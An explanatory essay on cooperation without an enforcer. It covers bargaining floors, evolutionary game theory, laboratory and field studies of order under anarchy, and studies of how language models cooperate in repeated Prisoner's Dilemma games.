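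The proposed repair is to offer the floor only if the other player bargains no harder than it would have without the offer. In the example, B would lose the floor by holding out, so it would go back to settling for 20. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this repair looks straightforward but says it still needs to check the formal details. Its *Summer Update 2026* lists new tests of AI models, explanatory writing and a benchmark for research on safe Pareto improvements, but no corrected proof.

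Even with a proof, the repair would require a lot of transparency, because A would have to verify both how B's program bargains now and how it would have bargained if A had made no offer. The repair also may not work against players who never renegotiate. Such a player might not examine A's program closely, and might demand more from anyone who seems willing to soften the effects of conflict.

According to Macé and colleagues, Matthew Rabin and Vasco Santos had already shown that players in bargaining problems get at least the Pareto meet minimum in equilibrium. But that result assumes the players know each other's strategies exactly, and agents who make incompatible demands have usually misjudged each other.

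### What the floor is worth

The floor helps an agent only if conflict is worse for it than complete surrender. This can be true of nuclear war, where the floor would rule out annihilation if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. The floor doesn't help A and B in the disarmament example. They could divide the 200 units in any way, so each agent's worst efficient outcome gives it 0, while anarchy already gives A 60 and B 20. If we count only the agreements that both would prefer to anarchy, the floor rises to (60, 20), which is still no better than anarchy.

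The guarantee also allows very unequal deals. In Costly War, A could take all 100 units and B would still get its floor of 0. Both countries would also be at their floors if they left the territory empty for ever. B could have got 0 without any special program by surrendering at the start, but the floor lets B hold out for more without risking −50.

This makes it more useful when combined with a policy of refusing unfair terms. Suppose again that A demands 60 and B thinks 50 each is fair. If refusal means war, B has to refuse about 9 per cent of the time to make the demand unprofitable, and B averages about 31.8. If refusal leads to the floor, B has to refuse about 17 per cent of the time, because each refusal hurts A less. But each refusal also hurts B less, so B's average rises to about 33.3. In both cases A averages no more than 50, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B considers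 fair.

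## Can a social contract evolve without being agreed?

Bargaining requires foresight, especially between programs that read each other and renegotiate. Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads among agents without foresight. The agents meet, play a game and receive payoffs. Behaviour that earns more becomes more common, either because those who behave that way have more offspring or because others copy them. If peaceful behaviour can spread this way, a population could end up with a social contract that nobody proposed or agreed to.

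### How successful behaviour spreads

The standard model is the *replicator dynamics*. Let *x* be the share of a large population that uses some strategy, *P* the average payoff of those who use it, and *A* the average payoff in the whole population. The share changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*P* − *A*).

A strategy spreads when it earns more than average and declines when it earns less. With only two strategies, whose payoffs are *P*₁ and *P*₂, the first strategy's share of the population, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(*P*₁ − *P*₂). Hauert (2010) uses this equation in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* to show that contributors to a common pool die out when others can take a share without contributing.

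The same happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma if agents meet at random. When a share *x* of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2*x* points and defectors average 1 + 2*x*. Defectors always average one point more, so they take over even if they start out rare.

In the assurance game, peaceful agents average 4*x* and attackers average 2 + *x*, so the share of peaceful agents changes at the rate

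*x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 2).

Peace spreads only if more than two thirds of the population starts out peaceful. If 70 per cent start out peaceful, everyone ends up peaceful, but if only 60 per cent do, everyone ends up attacking. A single reasoning agent likewise stays peaceful only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other agent will. The thresholds match because, when agents meet at random, the share of peaceful agents is also the chance of meeting one.

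Even when agents deal with each other repeatedly, cooperators may do better than defectors only if there are enough of them. Suppose agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another. Some cooperate until their partner defects and then defect forever, while the rest always defect. Over the whole relationship, two of these retaliators get 5 each on average and two defectors get 2.5 each. When the two types meet, the retaliator gets 1.5 and the defector 4.5. Retaliators therefore do better only if they make up more than two thirds of the population. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, makes the same point with tit-for-tat and slightly different payoffs. Such models explain how cooperation lasts once it is common, but not how it becomes common.

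Chance makes things worse. If agents occasionally experiment, a run of chance changes can move a population from war to peace or back. But ending a war requires about two thirds of the agents to change, while ending a peace requires only about a third. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms reports that populations facing this kind of imbalance spend almost all their time in the bad equilibrium when experiments are rare. Placing agents in a circle, where each meets only its neighbours, can make them reach the bad equilibrium faster.

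### Meeting one's own kind

Skyrms's solution is to drop the assumption that agents meet at random. Suppose an agent meets its own kind with probability *r*, and otherwise meets someone at random. A peaceful agent then averages 4*r* + 4(1 − *r*)*x*, and an attacker averages 2 + (1 − *r*)*x*. Peace spreads when

*x* > (2 − 4*r*) / (3(1 − *r*)).

| Extra chance of meeting one's own kind (*r*) | Share that must start peaceful |
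|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 22% |
| 0.5 | no minimum |

When *r* is one half, a few peaceful agents can convert a population of attackers, because the peaceful agents often meet each other and get a payoff of 4, while the attackers mostly get 2.

Cooperation in the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma also spreads if *r* is above one half. Skyrms argues that every explanation of how cooperation evolves in a true Prisoner's Dilemma relies on cooperators meeting each other more often than they would by chance. For example, relatives meet more often when families stay together. This correlation has to last in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defectors will return if agents start meeting at random again. But in the assurance game, a temporary correlation can establish a lasting contract, because nobody gains by attacking once everyone is peaceful.

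Signals are one source of correlation. Imagine a population of attackers in which a few agents start sending a new signal. These agents stay peaceful with anyone who sends it and attack everyone else. They get a payoff of 2 when they meet attackers, the same as attackers get from each other, but 4 when they meet their own kind, so they spread. The economist Arthur Robson called this a "secret handshake".

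In the assurance game used as the running example, attackers gain by faking the handshake signal, just as they do by falsely promising peace. But honest senders get more than fakers as long as they are more than two thirds of those sending the signal. A new signal starts with no fakers, and honest senders need that two-thirds majority only among its users, not in the whole population.

Fakers cause more trouble in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they always do better than honest senders. The Schweizer Monat essay *Trust, Signals, and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes the result as an unending race in which fakers take over one signal and cooperators start using another. Some cooperation survives, especially if many signals are available.

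Neighbourhoods can also produce correlation. Agents who interact only with those nearby form clusters, and peaceful agents inside a peaceful cluster never meet an attacker. Whether the cluster grows depends on how far the attackers around it can see. If they copy only their immediate neighbours, they may see only the peaceful agents at the edge, who suffer attacks. If they can see further, they see the agents in the middle doing well and copy them. Skyrms reports that a small cluster then reliably takes over.

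Agents can also learn whom to meet. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle simulated stag hunters and hare hunters who started by meeting at random and returned more often to partners with whom they had done well. Stag hunters soon hunted only with each other. When agents also sometimes copied the most successful member of the group, everyone became a stag hunter if partnerships changed quickly and strategies slowly, but hare hunting usually won if partnerships changed slowly, because stag hunters didn't find each other in time.

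This result may not carry over fully to the running assurance game. Unlike a hare hunter, an attacker does better with peaceful partners, so it has reason to seek them out. For the result to hold there, peaceful agents would have to be able to refuse attackers as partners.

Correlation can also favour harmful behaviour. Some *E. coli* bacteria make a poison that slows their own reproduction but kills other strains. In a stirred beaker, a few poisoners do too little damage to make up for their slower reproduction, and they die out. On a dish, where bacteria stay next to their neighbours, a clump of poisoners can take over. Skyrms uses this case to argue that feuds and pointless wars need an evolutionary explanation as much as kindness does.

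### How evolution divides a surplus

Evolution can also settle how agents share what they produce together, though not always well. Suppose two agents can divide 60 units and each demands 20, 30 or 40. Each gets what it demanded if the two demands total no more than 60, and otherwise both get nothing. If everyone demands 30, no agent gains by demanding a different amount.

But a population can also get stuck with half its members demanding 20 and the other half demanding 40. The modest half always get their 20 units. The greedy half get 40 when they meet someone modest and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average 20. A newcomer who asks for 30 succeeds only with modest partners and averages 15. The mixture is therefore stable, although everyone in it averages 10 units less than under equal shares.

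Skyrms (2013) reports in *Natural Social Contracts* that 62 per cent of possible starting points lead to equal shares in a game with these proportions. If agents can first exchange one of three meaningless signals, the figure rises to more than 98 per cent. Bargaining with neighbours also favours equal shares, because greedy agents do badly against each other.

Other kinds of correlation produce inequality. In a model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young that Skyrms describes, each agent has one of two visible tags, which mean nothing at the start. Agents can end up sharing equally with those who have the same tag, while agents with one tag demand and get two thirds of whatever they divide with agents who have the other. Axtell, Epstein and Young saw this as the spontaneous emergence of social classes.

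### Respect for possession

Hume thought that the rule of leaving others' possessions alone "acquires force by a slow progression", as people learn how inconvenient it is to break it. Evolutionary models show how such a rule could become established even among animals that can't understand the inconvenience.

In the *Hawk-Dove game*, two agents want the same thing, say a plot of land worth 4 to each. Hawks fight for it and doves retreat from hawks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, but fighting lowers each one's payoff by 3, so each averages −1. When two doves meet, one gives way at random, so each averages 2. With these payoffs, neither type can take over. The population settles at two thirds hawks, and everyone averages only 0.67 because there are so many fights.

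*Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018) adds a strategy called Possessor, which fights when it already holds the land and retreats when it doesn't. If agents own the land in half of their encounters, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Possessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Possessor** | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

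Possessors never fight each other, because both use possession to decide who retreats. In a population of Possessors, hawks get into costly fights with owners and doves give up land they could have kept, so both do worse than Possessors. Unlike peace in the assurance game, respect for possession can also spread without first reaching a threshold number of followers. A single Possessor does exactly as well as the hawks and doves around it, and does better as soon as it meets another Possessor.

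The biologist Larry Gilbert found something like this in swallowtail butterflies, whose males wait for females on hilltops and rarely challenge a male already there. He let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, so each behaved as its owner. When he released both on the same day, they fought for many minutes and injured each other badly. Gilbert never published the study, because a virus killed his butterflies before he finished, but others have described similar behaviour in a related species.

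The rule is stable only if each side's losses from a fight exceed half the value of the land. If those losses were 1 instead of 3, hawks would average 2.5 against Possessors and would take over. Taylor objects that people care too much about property for respect for it to be a convention. He is right where fighting does little harm relative to the value of the prize, but otherwise Hume is right.

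Yee's model doesn't explain why the holder, rather than the newcomer, keeps the land. The opposite rule, under which newcomers fight and holders retreat, would be just as stable with these payoffs, but Yee doesn't include it among the strategies. He notes that holders probably value their land more than newcomers do and can defend it better, which would favour the rule that holders keep it.

### Who pays for enforcement?

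Punishing rule-breakers costs something, so second-order free riders do better than punishers and should replace them. Evolutionary models ask when punishers can nevertheless spread.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares two ways of punishing. In its main example, groups of five drawn from a population of 100 can take part in a joint project. Each participant may contribute 1 unit, which triples in value and goes to the other participants in equal shares. If everyone contributes, each gains 2, and if nobody does, each gets 0. Anyone can stay out and earn 1 for certain.

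*Peer punishers* contribute to the project and then pay to fine each defector in their group. *Pool punishers* also contribute, but they pay 0.7 into a punishment fund before the project starts, much as people pay for a police force. Under either system, punishers may fine only defectors, or they may also fine people who contribute to the project but not to the punishment. The table shows how each system fares when people copy whoever earns more and rarely experiment.

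| | Peer punishment | Punishment fund |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff when everyone follows the rule | 2 | 1.3 |
| Time the punishers dominate, if only defectors face fines | 94% | 14% |
| Time the punishers dominate, if those who don't help to punish also face fines | 94% | almost 100% |
| Result if nobody can stay out | defectors take over | defectors take over |

Peer punishment is more efficient because punishers lose nothing when nobody defects. But when everyone contributes, those who would punish a defector look just like those who wouldn't, and both earn 2. The number of non-punishers can then drift upwards unnoticed until defectors can invade. Threatening to fine non-punishers makes no difference, since nobody can identify them until someone defects.

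A fund costs 0.7 per person even when there is nobody to punish, so anyone who contributes to the project without paying into the fund immediately does better. If these people are not fined, the fund soon collapses. But they are easy to identify because they haven't paid by the time the project begins, and a fund that fines them is almost impossible to displace.

When peer punishment competes with a punishment fund, peer punishers win if the fund fines only defectors. If it also fines people who don't pay into it, the fund eventually wins, although everyone's payoff falls from 2 to 1.3. The fund wins because peer punishment occasionally drifts into collapse, and once a fund has replaced it, the fund stays. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that the population trades efficiency for stability. In an experiment reported in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen,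 Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most people also chose the fund when it punished non-payers.

### Why being able to leave matters

Neither kind of punishment gets started in this model unless people can stay out of the project. A lone punisher among defectors lowers their own earnings by punishing all of them and deters hardly anyone. If people can stay out, defectors earning 0 start to copy people who earn 1 by staying out. Once nearly everyone has left, two contributors who happen to meet can earn 2 each, and others copy them. Defectors then return to exploit the contributors, and the cycle repeats. In each cycle, punishers may be the ones who restart the project, and when they are, defectors find it harder to return.

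*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) found the same pattern in an earlier model of peer punishment. Punishers dominated 72 per cent of the time when participation was voluntary, while defectors dominated almost all the time when it was compulsory. Fining people for staying out made cooperation less likely, reducing the punishers' share to 40 per cent.

Boyd and Mathew (2007) point out that this mechanism needs people who neither produce the common benefit nor consume it. Hunting meets this condition, because someone who gathers mushrooms instead gets no meat. Hauert and colleagues give the climate, which nobody can opt out of, as a case where they expect widespread defection. Peace among neighbours may be similar, since a person can leave an alliance but usually can't get out of reach of those who might attack.

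People may not need the option to leave if they can see whether a punishment fund exists before deciding whether to contribute. In the model in *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014), some people contribute only when somebody in their group has paid for punishment. These opportunists can spread among defectors by chance, because the two behave identically when there is no fund. A single payer is then enough to make every opportunist in a group contribute. With payoffs like those above, the population settles at about 23 per cent payers and 77 per cent opportunists, so a group of five has a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.77⁵) of including at least one payer. Opportunists avoid the cost of enforcement but do no better than payers on average, because they often end up in groups where nobody has paid and nobody contributes.

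These models assume that punishers punish the right people. *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) also allowed people to punish contributors, and found that punishment no longer increased cooperation. Rand and Nowak see punishment mostly as a way for people to protect themselves against competitors. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) included all 65 possible strategies, some of which paid into funds for punishing contributors. Such funds undermined cooperation when nobody could see in advance which funds existed. When everyone could, the mixture of opportunists and 23 per cent payers returned, and no other strategy could invade it.

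The case for evolved enforcement is weaker in very large populations. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that earlier work found punishment funds rarely emerge there, even if people can opt out, but that they can emerge if a second fund first rewards cooperators. Sigmund and colleagues also leave open who would control the people who run the fund, the problem de Jasay raised about rulers.

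### Explaining a rule and justifying it

Binmore built a theory of the social contract on ideas like these. Vlerick (2020), in *The Evolution of Social Contracts*, quotes his definition of a contract as a "self-policing agreement" to coordinate on one equilibrium in the "game of life", meaning all the dealings members of a society have with one another. Nobody has to sign such an agreement, because biological and cultural evolution select the equilibrium.

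Vlerick objects that theories of this kind explain how people coordinate but not how they overcome the temptation to free-ride, since a Prisoner's Dilemma has no good equilibrium to select. He thinks competition between groups explains much of how people overcome it, because groups with rules that restrain free riders do better than groups without them. The first part of this objection depends on how we describe the game. Once people meet repeatedly or pay into a punishment fund, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and Binmore's account applies. But a good equilibrium is then only one of many, and competition between groups could help explain why some societies reach it.

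Even a correct account of how a rule arose doesn't show that the rule is fair. Respect for possession is stable in Yee's model even if only one agent in ten owns any land, because those who own nothing can expect −1 from fighting and 0 from retreating. The society divided by tags is stable too, and so is permanent war. Skyrms accepts this, saying that evolutionary analysis "does not tell you what to do" and that existing social contracts are not altogether admirable.

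Evolution also does not show that a rule is rational to accept. People can have reason to follow an established rule even if they would all prefer another. Evolved behaviour may not even be an equilibrium among agents who reason. When *r* is 0.6, cooperation takes over in the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, but a cooperator who has already met her partner could still gain a point by defecting. Gauthier's critics raised the same objection to constrained maximizers.

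In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) tries to close this gap by arguing that repeated dealings create conventions, which let people know what to expect of each other and make it in their interest to keep agreements. That is a plausible account of how people become trustworthy. But Chiotis also claims that the most efficient conventions prevail if people are well enough informed, and the assurance game is a counterexample. Even when everyone knows all the payoffs, attacking still spreads if fewer than two thirds of people start out peaceful.

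Evolutionary models are more useful for working out how a bad contract could change. In the population where half demand 20 units and half demand 40, one person who switches to demanding 30 earns less. If more than a third of the population, drawn equally from both halves, switched at the same time, they would earn more than anyone else, and equal shares would spread. It might take a very long time for that many people to switch at once by chance, but people who can talk to each other could agree to do it.

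## What happens among people who live or play without an enforcer?

People who can talk to each other may agree to stop fighting, but then they have to keep the agreement. Economists have studied this in the laboratory by giving volunteers property that others can steal. They have also looked for order in places where governments were absent or wouldn't enforce anyone's claims.

### Hobbes's war in the laboratory

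Powell and Wilson (2008), in *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, tried to create a state of nature and test Buchanan's idea that people would unanimously agree to a contract against theft. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) built on their design in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*. Six students each started with 19 to 29 units, depending on their score in a quiz. Each unit earned money every second unless its owner moved it into attack or defence. An attack with *o* units against *d* units of defence succeeded with probability *o*/(*o* + *d*), the guns-and-butter formula with *m* = 1. A successful attacker usually took one unit. Players could send messages to everyone, and they didn't know that sessions would last 40 minutes.

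In half of the 12 sessions, players could also form groups with pooled defences and a private chat. Smith and colleagues wanted to see whether one protective group would absorb everyone and bring peace, as Nozick's account suggests. The share of units earning money was no higher in the sessions with groups. It averaged 27.7 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent in the sessions without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In one session, all six players joined the same group but kept robbing each other.

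Sessions varied widely around these averages. Two of the six sessions without groups averaged 61 and 88 per cent, while the other four averaged between 12 and 22 per cent. In the four sessions that reached complete peace (two of each kind), somebody had kept urging the others to stop stealing. In the most peaceful one, players agreed on a truce early and then argued about how to return what they had stolen. One player later broke the truce, the victim took a unit back, and the thefts stopped. In another session, one player's refusal prevented a truce that everyone else seemed to want.

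Peace therefore began with an agreement and lasted because players could retaliate. Groups may have made agreement harder by encouraging players to think of "us" and "them". Players used the words "they" and "them" about ten times per session when they could form groups, and about twice when they couldn't. In all six sessions without groups, someone proposed that everybody simply earn money, but this happened in only three of the six sessions with groups. This explanation is still a guess because there were so few sessions.

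Talking didn't reliably produce peace either. The sessions without groups were no more efficient overall than Powell and Wilson's eight sessions, in which players couldn't chat. Agreement also didn't protect everyone in time. Eight of the 72 players lost nearly all their units, although another player later gave units to two of them.

These players were also safer than people in a real state of nature. They could not hurt each other or steal money that others had already earned. The experimenters banned threats and side payments in the chat, and anyone who broke this rule would lose all their earnings.

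### The chance of another round

If people respond to the threat of retaliation, they should cooperate more when they are more likely to meet again. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* tested this by randomly deciding after each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma whether the same players would continue. Players cooperated more when the chance of another round was higher.

A higher chance of continuing also makes games longer, which might affect behaviour by itself. Dal Bó therefore compared these games with games of the same expected length that had a known last round. If another round is always 75 per cent likely, for example, the game lasts four rounds on average, so it is compared with a game of exactly four. As theory predicts, people cooperated more when they didn't know which round would be the last.

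Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium. But *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* notes that people often fail to cooperate even then. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports that a significant proportion of people always defect even when permanent retaliation could sustain cooperation, while others sometimes cooperate in a game played only once. The folk theorem allows both cooperation and defection in repeated games.

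### Choosing a group that punishes

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach studied what happens when people can leave a group whose rules they dislike. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, describes the experiment and reports a replication. The original had 84 participants in seven groups of 12, who played for 30 rounds. In each round, everyone chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to their community's project. The project multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among the community's members. Everyone received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning community could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

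At first, only 37 per cent chose the community with sanctions, and they earned less than the others. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen it. Its members contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while members of the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. If everyone had contributed fully and nobody had punished, each member would have earned 52.

Between 2019 and 2021, Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the cities. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants chose the community with sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the communities with sanctions didn't earn significantly more than those without. The pattern still looks robust, at least in Europe and with punishment this cheap.

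Second-order free riding, in which people contribute but leave punishment to others, was common but didn't destroy cooperation. Only about 22 per cent of high contributors in the original experiment punished anyone, and the figure ranged from 16 to 30 per cent in the replications.

Order here depended on both the freedom to leave and the threat of punishment, because people could choose to move to a place where others might punish them. Nobody could keep newcomers out or steal tokens. Participants also couldn't recognise each other from one round to the next, which made it hard to take revenge on a particular punisher. Real communities rarely offer all these protections.

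### When people punish cooperators

Punishment can do more harm when people use it for revenge. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each member could contribute up to 20 tokens, and each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to all four members. As in the 2006 experiment, each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

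In every city, some people punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities people punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The table shows average contributions in five of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
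| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were lowest where people most often punished cooperators. Much of this antisocial punishment seems to be revenge, because people who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round, even though they didn't know who had punished them.

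*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that the link between antisocial punishment and low cooperation across societies is only a correlation. In its experiment, which varied how many people cooperated, more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. The effect of punishment also depends on the type of project. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran experiments in southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment again hurt cooperation in the standard game, but punishment was effective when the lowest contribution determined what the whole group got.

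Herrmann and colleagues also found that antisocial punishment was weaker in countries where the rule of law was stronger and where more people condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They concluded that informal punishment works best alongside effective courts and police, rather than as a replacement for them. These results are evidence against Taylor's suspicion that states weaken habits of mutual help.

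They also make it hard to learn from laboratory experiments about life without a state. Most participants grew up under a government and may bring its norms with them. *The cost of noise* discusses this as an explanation for the differences between societies. Students in Boston may punish free riders and spare cooperators because they are used to fair courts. An experiment can remove the enforcer for an hour, but it can't show how these students, or their children, would behave if the students had never had one.

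### Pirates, bandits and Somalia

People have also had to organise themselves without a government for much longer than an hour. In *Anarchy Unbound*, the economist Peter Leeson uses three such cases to argue that anarchy works better than most people think.

Pirates in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries couldn't take each other to court, so crews wrote down rules for dividing loot, punishing theft and compensating the injured. Everyone had to consent before the ship sailed, and anyone who disliked the rules could leave. The crew elected the captain, and also a quartermaster who settled disputes, applied the punishments and limited the captain's power. According to Leeson, conflict between pirates was rare.

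The crew's agreement was a social contract that relied on the right to leave before the voyage and on punishment during it. But it covered only the crew, and its purpose was to help them rob others more effectively.

Leeson's second case comes from late nineteenth-century Angola, where middlemen collected goods from villages in the interior and carried them to European exporters on the coast. The middlemen were often strong enough to take the goods without paying, so villagers stopped producing goods in advance. Middlemen who found nothing to steal could go home with nothing or pay now for goods they would collect later. Those who paid had reason to keep their debtors alive and protect them from other raiders. When they returned, the only goods available were the ones the villagers owed them.

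Credit made repeated dealings worth more to the middlemen than a single raid, even though they were stronger than the villagers. Their strength may also have helped the system work by giving villagers a reason to repay. But villagers were safe only as long as they kept no stores worth taking, and middlemen had no reason to protect people who owed them nothing.

The third case is Somalia, where the government collapsed in 1991 and had no effective replacement for more than fifteen years. Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare before and after the collapse and found that 14 had clearly improved. For example, infant mortality had fallen by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by nearly 20 percentage points. He credits privately provided services and the end of a predatory dictatorship, but acknowledges that Somalia remained extremely poor.

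This is reasonable evidence that a very bad government can be worse than none. But a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of losing the government from everything else that changed. National averages also don't show who lacked protection, or how much of the remaining order depended on agreement rather than on armed groups.

### Can such order grow, and can it last?

The economist Dani Rodrik replied to Leeson that agreements without an enforcer don't work on a large scale. People need to be able to identify and punish cheaters, which is difficult when a group is large and its membership constantly changes. Rodrik asked whether pirate rules would have survived if there had been millions of pirates, free to join a rival ship mid-voyage. He argued that no society has become prosperous without a state.

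Leeson answered that traders don't have to punish cheats they can avoid. In precolonial Africa, some long-distance traders adopted the religious practices and customs of the strangers they hoped to trade with. Leeson thinks this was too burdensome to be worthwhile for anyone planning to cheat. But adopting local customs and religion offers less protection against someone planning a single very large fraud.

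His modern example is international trade. The International Chamber of Commerce estimated that parties voluntarily comply with 90 per cent of its arbitration decisions, and trade was already growing before a 1958 treaty helped national courts enforce such decisions. The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because parties may comply to avoid going to court. The growth before the treaty is better evidence, though these traders also lived under states with courts.

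Randall Holcombe, another economist, agreed with Leeson's examples but doubted that anarchy would last. As a child, he saw his father pay a boy a dollar to watch their parked car, and he suspects that the boy would have damaged it if his father had refused. He worries that protection rackets would fight over territory, merge, and eventually become governments worse than today's. Bruce Benson, who is more sympathetic to anarchy, thinks that communities can usually expel an extortionist before he becomes too powerful. He thinks the danger comes from outside raiders who find people who can't move their wealth because it is tied to land. Leeson replied that limited governments aren't stable either, since they have tended to grow.

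### Drug gangs in Merseyside

Criminal groups also need ways to divide territory, since no court will protect a drug dealer's claim to a street corner. Campana, Giovannetti and colleagues (2025), in *Criminal Property Rights Suppress Violence in Urban Drug Markets*, studied how 134 groups did this in Merseyside, the English county that includes Liverpool. They used police records of 106,610 incidents between January 2015 and April 2018, and divided the county into 180 areas of about 8,000 people each. They used the number of drug-dealing crimes to measure how much money an area offered. They measured control by how many days in a row a single group was responsible for all the recorded gang crime in an area. Days without any such crime didn't break the streak.

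The areas with the most drug dealing had the most groups and the most gang violence. Streaks were longest in the middle range, where there was less violence. Campana and colleagues interpret this as a form of property, in which groups avoid areas they expect a rival to be using.

Their model explains why this might work for some areas and not others. Three groups choose among three areas, and whoever arrives second at an area suffers a loss and leaves. Suppose the areas are worth 10, 6 and 3, and the loss from a clash is 1. If each group is out working more than 87.5 per cent of the time, a rival's area is probably occupied, so each group keeps to its own. Between 80 and 87.5 per cent, one group holds the middle area while the other two sometimes clash over the best one. Below 80 per cent, clashes spread to the middle area. Policing that makes gangs less active could therefore increase violence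 between them, because each becomes more willing to risk a clash in the hope of finding a good area empty.

In this model, order depends on repeated encounters and fear of a clash, and requires no agreement. But the evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests, and Campana and colleagues describe it as descriptive rather than causal. They also chose the level of gang activity that made the model resemble the data, so the resemblance isn't an independent test. Their measure of control also depends on how many crimes are recorded. If two groups took turns at random, an area with ten times as many recorded crimes would have streaks about a tenth as long, even though neither group controlled it. This could explain why streaks are short in the busiest areas, but not why they are longer in moderately busy areas than in the quietest ones.

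The police records contain no information about victims, so they can't show whether people living in a gang's territory were safer when its rivals stayed away.

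## Do AI agents cooperate when nobody makes them?

Language models bring tendencies they learned in training, which vary between developers and versions, much as people in a laboratory may bring habits from societies with courts and police. Companies have begun to let these models negotiate, buy and sell for people, often with another model on the other side. To study these models, researchers describe a game in words, ask a model for its move, tell it what the other player did, and repeat.

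### From forgiving to calculating

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three early language models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than people do in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving towards opponents who rarely defected, but GPT-4 always defected once its opponent had defected a single time.

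Models can cooperate a lot without responding to incentives. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds with either a fixed partner or changing ones. People in an earlier experiment had cooperated more with a fixed partner (56 per cent of the time) than with changing ones (28.5 per cent), as the theory of repeated games would suggest. Three of the models cooperated at least 87 per cent of the time in both conditions, and the other two cooperated more when partners changed. The study had only one run per model and condition, but these models don't seem to have been cooperating for the sake of future rounds.

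Later models cooperated less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering cooperated less and were less willing to punish those who broke norms. Groups that included these models earned less over repeated games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told every model to maximize its own points, which made defection the right answer in one-off dilemmas. Recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

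Results from repeated games are more mixed. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Most of the games about cooperation lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. Over successive versions, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while that of Google's Gemini Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. The table shows how often three models cooperated.

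| | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for most of the game and defected at the end, much as a payoff maximizer should against an opponent that will probably cooperate as long as its partner does. Claude Opus 4.6 usually didn't defect at the end, even though it would have gained by doing so. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but can't rule out that it didn't reason back from the last round.

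The overall cooperation rates aren't quite comparable because the models faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano played against other models as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, once each per game. If a model's cooperation depends on what its partner does, its rate will vary with its opponents. The difference between these two models is still real, because GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even when its partner had just done so.

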